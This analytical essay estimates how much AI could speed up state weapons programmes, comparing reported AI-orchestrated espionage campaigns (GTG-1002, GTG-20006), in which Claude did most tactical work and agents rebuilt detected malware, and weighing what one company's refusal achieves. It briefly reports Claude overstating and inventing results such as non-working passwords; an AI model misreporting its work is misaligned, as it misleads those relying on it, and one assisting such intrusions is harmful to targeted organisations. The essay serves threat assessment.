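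The Los Alamos arrangement shows that a government can use the best commercial models in secret work if its own companies make them, as in the United States, because it can have one installed inside its laboratory. The military researcher's internal network suggests that China can do something similar with its own developers' models. Yemen, Libya or 1980s Iraq could not have asked a domestic supplier for this.

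Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up work at Los Alamos or Livermore would be hard to apply to a state seeking its first weapon. The American laboratories mostly maintain and modernise existing weapons. A tool that helped them check a change to an old design in three weeks instead of six would double the speed of that task, but a new programme would have no old design to check.

The laboratories could still produce better evidence than an AI company can, because they see the whole project. They know when a calculation was ready, who was waiting for it and whether the next test worked. They could run a randomised trial in which some of their jobs are done with an AI assistant and others without. Comparing a project with its original schedule would be much less convincing, since planners who know an assistant is available may set shorter deadlines from the start.

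## State cyber operations as a comparison

Almost all the work of breaking into a foreign ministry's network happens at a computer. Hackers don't have to build a plant, they often learn within minutes whether an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt does them little harm. If AI speeds up well-funded state teams a lot anywhere, it should do so in cyber operations.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI tool can make 95 percent of a ten-week hacking operation four times as fast, and that the other 5 percent is waiting, for example for a superior to approve the next step. The operation then takes just under three weeks, a speed-up factor of about 3.5. The same tool sped up the invented weapons programme by a factor of only 1.23, because only a quarter of that programme's critical path was desk work.

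### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

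The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. People supplied the other 10 to 20 percent of the effort, mainly by choosing targets and approving the most consequential steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

A person who spends ten minutes on each four-hour stretch of AI work could in theory supervise about 25 such stretches at once, which is close to the number of organisations the group attacked. The main benefit may therefore have been letting a small staff attack many targets at the same time. Anthropic does not estimate how long human hackers would have needed for any one target, so nobody can calculate a speed-up factor.

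The 80 to 90 percent figure for Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much Claude sped up the operation. If people would otherwise have done everything Claude did, each member of staff could handle five to ten times as much work. But cheap AI labour also encourages work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as cataloguing hundreds of systems of little interest.

Outsiders have good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security companies could look for. It based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests to Claude, so it would have missed work that people did elsewhere, including much of the building of the system that directed Claude. It also cites peak rates of several operations per second as proof that the AI was working autonomously. Those rates rule out a person typing, but ordinary scripts,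 which state hackers already had, could reach them long before language models existed.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. This made the group's work harder, because people had to check everything it reported. It might also help explain why so few attacks succeeded, but the targets may just have been well defended. We can't tell whether "a handful out of 30" is good or bad without knowing how often human teams typically succeed against similar targets.

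### A Russian-linked group in 2026

The second case, GTG-20006, comes from the same September 2026 report as the missile software cases. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

The group used AI at every stage. People made each targeting decision but otherwise intervened mainly to refine the automated workflows. The group took mail from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

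This account is easier to check than the one about GTG-1002 because Anthropic published technical indicators and its attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. Microsoft had also described part of the same activity in July.

When security products detected hackers' software, the hackers used to have to stop and rebuild their tools. GTG-20006 had AI agents do the rebuilding automatically, which is the strongest evidence that AI sped up the group's work. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now recover faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". If that is right, AI shortened a delay that defenders had imposed on the group, much as a faster search for suppliers could shorten the delays that sanctions impose on a weapons programme. But Anthropic does not report how long a rebuild took before or after the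 group adopted AI.

### Speed, scale and depth

In the September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Scale is how many targets an attacker can handle, and depth is how far into each target it can get. Speed is the closest of the three to what acceleration means for weapons programmes.

All three measures need a baseline, and Anthropic doesn't measure one. It says that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators "even just a year ago", which is an informed judgement about a hypothetical team. For speed, it reports that some criminal break-ins took two to three hours, but doesn't say how long similar ones took before. Scale is easier to count, but a large staff could explain 20 targets as well as a good AI tool could.

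A better baseline might exist for GTG-20006. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, investigators have years of records of its earlier operations. They could compare how many organisations it attacked each month, and how quickly it recovered from detection, before and after it adopted AI. The comparison would be imperfect because the war in Ukraine has also changed what Russian spies want and how urgently.

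Anthropic also studied a much larger group of users in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers matched the users' actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports a total of 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account.

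A count of actions shows the range of what people tried with Claude, but not how much time they saved or what they would have managed with other tools. Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts from a larger group it had banned, selecting those with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours heavy users over people who asked only a few questions.

### How Google's assessment changed

Google has reported on the same subject repeatedly, so its assessments show more clearly how opinion has changed. In January, Google (2025) published a study of how government-backed groups used Gemini, its AI assistant. TechTarget reports that the study identified groups from more than 20 countries, but that they had failed to find new techniques or vulnerabilities with Gemini's help. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later said that attackers had until then used Gemini mostly for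 productivity gains.

By November 2025, Google (2025) thought attackers had gone beyond using AI to work faster and were deploying malware with AI built into it. In February 2026, Google called language models "essential tools" for government-backed groups, which used them for technical research, targeting and deceptive messages. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that state groups had still not achieved a paradigm shift. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale application" of AI.

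By September, the tone was even stronger. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, assumed every attacker was now using AI and had benefited from it. It also describes attackers who planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

Google's report of 16 November 2026 went furthest, describing the first attackers the company had found who had fully automated both the search for software flaws and the attacks that exploited them, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). But this may not have been a state operation. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that the evidence included Russian-language comments and an apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*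 mentions a clearer sign of state interest, evidence that a group linked to China was building its own automated attack system.

In less than 22 months, Google went from describing an office aid to describing systems that could run several stages of an attack. Part of the change comes from better visibility. The first study looked mainly at activity on Gemini, while the later reports also draw on Google's investigations of break-ins, some of which involved other companies' models. Google also sells protection against these attacks, and it announced a new defensive product alongside the November findings. But Anthropic saw a similar change among its own users, so better visibility and marketing probably don't account for all of it.

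Hultquist told reporters that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, not necessarily using new methods. Google's figures partly support this. Between January and August 2026, the number of published software flaws and the number of working attacks on such flaws both nearly doubled. Attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker rose much less, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although they jumped to 22 in August.

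These figures are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but they cover every kind of attacker, and AI also helps defenders find and publish flaws. Google's explanation for the difference, as reported by NTN24, is that a published flaw comes with a small set of documents for a model to work from, while finding an unknown one requires a much broader search. AI might likewise help a weapons programme more with problems that already have published solutions than with new ones.

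Google found that the automated tools, though fast, produced conspicuous traffic and left recognisable traces, which makes them easier to detect. A spy agency that wants to read a ministry's mail for two years might therefore prefer to work more slowly than a criminal who wants to steal data in an afternoon.

### The shrinking gap between states and individuals

Anthropic thinks AI has "leveled the playing field" between states and everyone else, so that what separates them is "no longer sophistication but intent". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) attributes a similar view to Google. The table compares the two state-linked operations with two others from Anthropic's reports.

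| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Organisations targeted | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | A Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, and a national identity database |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Access to an education-technology company and a retailer, and citizen records from a government agency |
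| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 |

Numerically, the lone activist did at least as well as the state groups. But the activist's targets included political parties, news outlets and think tanks, which are usually easier to break into than a large technology company or a defence ministry. The comparison may also make individuals look more capable relative to states than they are, because a state's best hackers may be using private models that Anthropic cannot see.

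Some of a state's advantages are unrelated to technical skill. GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which an individual could not do. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a human directed every step. A state with experienced people to direct the work may still do more damage with the same tool.

If the gap really has narrowed, that suggests AI helps individuals proportionally more than it helps well-staffed states. Suppose a state unit has 40 hackers, and an AI tool adds the equivalent of ten more for anyone who uses it. The unit's capacity rises from 40 to 50, a factor of 1.25, while a lone hacker's rises from 1 to 11. The state's lead falls from 40 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. If the tool instead made every hacker ten times as productive, both would gain a factor of 10 and the lead would stay at 40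 to 1.

The state can respond by buying more AI. If it ran enough agents to do the work of 100 people, its capacity would be 140 and its lead nearly 13 to 1. It would need people to direct the agents and check their results. GTG-1002's AI invented findings, which suggests that checking could take a lot of their time.

In weapons development, much of a state's lead over a small group comes from factories, materials and test sites, so better software would narrow that gap less than in cyber operations. It could do more to narrow the gap between rich and poor states that already have industrial facilities but differ in how many programmers and analysts they can employ. A rich state could then finish a weapon somewhat sooner even as its lead over poorer rivals shrinks.

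### How far the comparison carries over to weapons

The hacking cases are most relevant to the parts of a weapons programme that consist of software, analysis and searching. Building and testing still limit how much a speed-up in those parts can shorten the whole programme.

Hacking is also unusually tolerant of failure. If an attack has one chance in ten of succeeding, 30 independent attacks have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one success, which may be all a spy agency needs. A weapon, by contrast, is useful only if all its essential parts work. If it has 30 of them and each has a 90 percent chance of working the first time, the chance that they all do is only 4 percent. A hacker can therefore gain a lot from mediocre attempts that take little effort, while such attempts are nearly worthless to an engineer with one test rocket.

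In one respect, the comparison might understate what AI could do for weapons programmes. Hackers face defenders who are also adopting AI, which may cancel out some of the attackers' gains. A laboratory working on a physics problem has no such opponent, although customs officers and foreign intelligence services trying to delay the programme can also use AI.

Hackers can also speed up a weapons programme directly by stealing work it would otherwise have to do. GTG-20006 took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from a manufacturer, then spent several days working out how the product was built, which parts it contained and who supplied them. A state that wanted a similar drone could save months of designing and searching for suppliers. It would still have to obtain the parts and learn to make the system reliably. James Frank warned after the Nth Country Experiment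 that people can learn facts from stolen plans much more easily than they can gain understanding.

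## What specialists conclude and where they disagree

Nobody has published a comparison of the same state weapons programme with and without AI tools, so governments have to rely on specialists' judgements. How much weight those judgements deserve depends on who made them, what method was used, and which attackers the specialists had in mind.

The most systematic collection of specialist opinion is *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which draws on a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded it. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological and 17 to 34 on chemical. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps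 programmes with existing expertise and money more than it helps newcomers.

That is the closest thing to a collective judgement on state programmes, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much time AI saves. Specialists who expect it to cut a month from a ten-year programme and those who expect it to cut three years can both agree that it speeds up the work. The researchers also chose people who advise governments, mostly from the United States and its allies. People with similar jobs tend to read the same reports, so forty matching answers from them are weaker evidence than forty independent ones. Specialists can also be wrong as a group, as they were about METR's first trial of AI in programming.

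### Whom the official assessments are about

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) writes mainly about states in its annual threat assessment, published in March. The section on weapons of mass destruction attributes new and expanding programmes to governments' fears and rivalries and does not mention AI. The separate section on AI says only that the technology could "aid in weapons and systems design". This limited coverage is weak evidence that AI matters little, because the assessment looks mainly at the coming year, and a tool that took two years off a ten-year programme would hardly show in that time. The assessment is also unclassified, so it may leave out relevant findings.

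In RAND's *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) consider both states and other groups, drawing on five workshops with experts in AI safety and deterrence. They think AI could enable more sophisticated or destabilising weapons, and could also improve detection and crisis response. The workshops produced a list of research priorities, which suggests that the participants regarded the size of the effect as an open question.

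Other well-known assessments cover states in less detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons. The US Department of Homeland Security published a report on the same dangers in 2024. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) summarises it as a warning about "malicious actors", for whom access to a laboratory was still a hurdle. States with their own laboratories do not face that hurdle.

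### How Anthropic's view changed in 2026

Anthropic has published several judgements on well-funded teams within a few months, which is unusual. In its February risk report, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By June, it thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it still placed the model below CB-2.

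In February, specialists who tested Opus 4.6 called it a useful "force multiplier" for the speed and breadth of research, and in June other panels said much the same of Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about the two models' uplift. It had other evidence in June, including the crop-disease exercise, but readers evidently cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a model saves a team days or years.

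The threshold also changed. Under the February wording, a model met it if it could "significantly help" teams such as moderately resourced groups with expert backing to produce novel weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, a model meets it if it can stand in for scarce experts. Mythos 5 would arguably have come close to meeting the February threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says Anthropic assessed whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them, but the threshold mentions only replacement.

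The August risk report changed less for states than the headlines suggested. According to a news report carried by the trading site Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed CB-1, the lower threshold, whereas in February it said only that they might have. It still does not think they can replace the experts needed for novel weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company sees signs that its models' ability to automate research, which somebody could misuse, is accelerating. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, so it was slightly out of date when it appeared (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

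### States that already have experts

One view is that a state gains little from AI because it already employs people who know the work. Bajema and Zarka ask what problem AI would solve, since scientists answered many of the technical questions decades ago and what remains is often a shortage of materials, buildings or recruits. They summarise the nuclear evidence as showing that AI is of limited use to advanced nuclear states that have already optimised their designs, and of more use to countries starting out. The experts they interviewed also complained that risk analysts expect too much novelty, when many states prefer methods they know will work.

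The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because it thinks knowledge can speed up their development much more, whereas access to materials limits nuclear programmes. Bajema and Zarka likewise describe the core barriers to nuclear weapons as physical, expensive and deeply technical.

But a state with experts may still have too few of them, and their work may still fail. Russia has more experience with nuclear weapons than almost any other state, yet the U.S. Intelligence Community reports that it is modernising its arsenal despite multiple failed tests of new systems. The assessment does not give the causes. If some were mistakes that a careful second reader could have caught, even experienced specialists could benefit from AI tools that check their work. The tools might also save experts time on calculations they already know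 how to do.

### Teams that can judge the output

The opposite view is that trained teams gain the most. A model's advice mixes good suggestions with confidently stated errors, and it takes training to tell them apart and a laboratory to act on the good ones. Many of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers. They thought states with strong technical staff and resources stood to gain the most. Anthropic's June statement on well-resourced actors is consistent with this view.

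Bajema and Zarka therefore support both sides, reporting that capable states gain most and that advanced nuclear states gain little. The two findings are compatible if advice helps only when a team can use it and didn't already know it. Multiplying the share of advice the team can use by the share it didn't already know gives the share that helps. The figures below are invented.

| Team | Share of the advice it can use | Share of that advice that is new to it | Share that helps |
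|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10 percent | 90 percent | 9 percent |
| Trained scientists new to weapons work | 60 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Veterans of an established programme | 95 percent | 10 percent | 9.5 percent |

People with a middling level of expertise gain most. This matches a table of trends that Bajema and Zarka's team drew up with a group of experts, separately from the survey. For biological weapons, they expected the greatest uplift to go to scientists without weapons experience and to state programmes attempting something new. The US Energy Department similarly concluded in 1998 that powerful computers would help most where a state had some test data and room to improve.

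The table covers only advice. An assistant also does work, such as writing code or drafting a plan, which helps veterans even when they learn nothing.

Two things weaken the case for large gains by trained teams. First, part of what Bajema and Zarka say about advanced states concerns custom models trained on secret data, which are not general-purpose tools. A state that builds one has to pay for it and find the data. Second, people who understand AI and people who understand weapons rarely work in the same team, and the interviewees expected bureaucratic inertia and rivalry between departments to slow or even derail attempts to combine their expertise. A ready-made assistant needs less of this cooperation than a custom model, but someone still has to approve its use.

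### Whether politics matters more than technology

Cross and Carus think the debate overstates the role of technology. In their view, governments decide whether to start biological weapons programmes based on how useful they think the weapons are, what they fear and which advisers influence them. Some past programmes began because an influential scientist was enthusiastic, and found a military purpose only later. No more than ten states had offensive programmes at any one time, with the peak in the late 1970s. Biology has advanced greatly since then, yet the number of suspected programmes is now at or near a historic low.

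Cross and Carus's best evidence is that the number of programmes they count has not risen over the past forty years, as it should have if easier science led to more weapons. But they also say that intelligence agencies can hardly detect a small secret programme, because its research looks like civilian science, and they note that the United States badly underestimated the Soviet effort. Their count therefore includes only programmes that somebody noticed, and it could miss the kind that modern tools would make easier.

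The intelligence assessment only partly supports Cross and Carus. Like them, it attributes programmes to threat perceptions, and it says that most states with chemical or biological weapons developed them for limited uses such as targeted killings. But it also says that some states have recently pursued or expanded large-scale battlefield capabilities, and that adversaries probably keep their programmes partly because they believe the United States and its allies have such programmes too. Cross and Carus see no evidence that states consider their own biological weapons an effective answer to an adversary's.

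Even if they are right about why programmes exist, their argument has little bearing on speed. The length of a programme matters only after a government has decided to build a weapon. Once it has also paid for the staff, a tool can shorten the work whatever the motive was. The US assessment makes its estimate for an Iranian missile conditional on such a decision. According to the assessment, Iran, before the war of 2026, could have developed a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so".

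The two are not fully separate, though. Cross and Carus accept that capabilities can shape intentions, so a leader who would never begin a twelve-year project might begin a six-year one. A shorter programme also leaves less time for political events to end it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a coup, an election or a treaty ends the programme. The invented 120-month programme then has a 60 percent chance of lasting long enough to finish. If AI shortens it to 97.5 months, the chance rises to 66 percent, even if no single task becomes more likely to succeed.

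### If one company refuses

A company that keeps its model away from a weapons programme may achieve little if the programme can use another company's model. Anthropic measures marginal risk for this reason. It also gives the argument some weight in its policy, which does not bind it to recommendations that competitors ignore. But Anthropic does not conclude that refusing is pointless, and it bans users it catches using its model for such work.

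The measured gaps between open-weight and closed models are short. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. On Anthropic's simulated weapons and intelligence tasks, open-weight models typically scored between its Sonnet and Mythos models.

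Four months is a small part of a programme that lasts years. In the invented 120-month programme, a quarter of the critical path is desk work, and an assistant makes that work four times faster. Suppose the company refuses to serve the programme, and an equally good open-weight model appears four months later. To exaggerate the loss, assume the programme has no AI until then. If desk work is spread evenly, the 116 months of work left at that point take 94.25 months with the new model. The programme therefore finishes after 98.25 months instead of 97.5, a delay of about three weeks.

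| What the programme goes without | Delay, desk share 25 percent | Delay, desk share 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the first 4 months | 0.75 months | 1.8 months |
| AI for the first 7 months | 1.3 months | 3.2 months |
| AI for the first 24 months | 4.5 months | 10.8 months |
| AI for the whole programme | 22.5 months | 54 months |

The delay is longer if the desk work comes first. In that case, a four-month wait costs three months.

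Commercial models will keep improving, so a programme that relies on open-weight models will always be behind. But as long as the four-month lag does not grow, this will delay the programme by at most four months. It could wait four months, then repeat each step of a programme that uses the newest commercial models, with equally good tools at each step, and finish four months after it.

The same lag matters more for hacking. A ten-week operation ends before open-weight models catch up, so the hackers would have to use an older model throughout.

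The first row of the table is a rough estimate of what one supplier adds, and the last row is a rough estimate of what AI in general adds. The last estimate is thirty times the first, so people who say "AI will speed up weapons programmes" and people who say "our model adds very little" can both be right about the same programme.

### Where the four-month figure could mislead

An average lag is a poor guide to the lag on any particular task. Open-weight models could match the leading models on most tests within four months and still fail for three years at the one task a programme needs. CB-2 concerns a rare ability of this kind. If a programme were stuck on a problem that only one company's model could solve, it might wait much longer than the average for an open-weight model that could solve it.

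The best model may not be on sale. Axios reports that Anthropic uses a model called "Model 2" internally and has no plans to release it, although it is noticeably better at many internal tasks. Comparing open-weight models only with commercial products can therefore understate how far they trail the best models.

A more serious problem is that the alternatives partly depend on the company that refuses. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic has reported large-scale copying of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), the only misuse case that involved its strongest models, Fable or Mythos, was an attempt at illicit distillation. The company's February risk report lists copying, leaks and the example it sets to investors as ways it may be helping others to build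 powerful models sooner.

Some of the capability that a state finds elsewhere may therefore have come from the company that refused it. If open-weight models would lag by twelve months without copying, instead of four, a company that both refused the programme and prevented the copying would delay it by 2.25 months in the 25 percent version. That is three times the delay from refusing alone, but only a tenth of the 22.5 months that AI saves in total.

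A state could also steal the model. In February, Anthropic thought its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excluded state-backed ones. It has since judged that a determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards. At least one state likely to try has relevant experience, since the US assessment says North Korea uses cyber espionage to fill gaps in its weapons programmes.

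A state that stole a model would not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, and the company could not ban the state from using it afterwards. But if open-weight models really catch up in four to seven months, the state would gain the stolen model's abilities only that much earlier. It would have to steal again to stay ahead, because a stolen model does not improve by itself. Theft is most useful to a state when the lag is long, which is also when a company's refusal to provide access would otherwise matter most. A company therefore needs good security for its refusal to be effective.

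The small figure for one supplier also assumes that all the others keep supplying their tools. If three companies offered equally good assistants and there were no open-weight models, one company's withdrawal would not delay the programme, but the withdrawal of all three would delay it by 22.5 months. Anthropic's measure of absolute risk, which estimates what would happen if every developer behaved as Anthropic does, is meant to account for this. It is more useful than marginal risk to a government negotiating rules for the whole industry, though marginal risk is a better guide to what one company can achieve alone.
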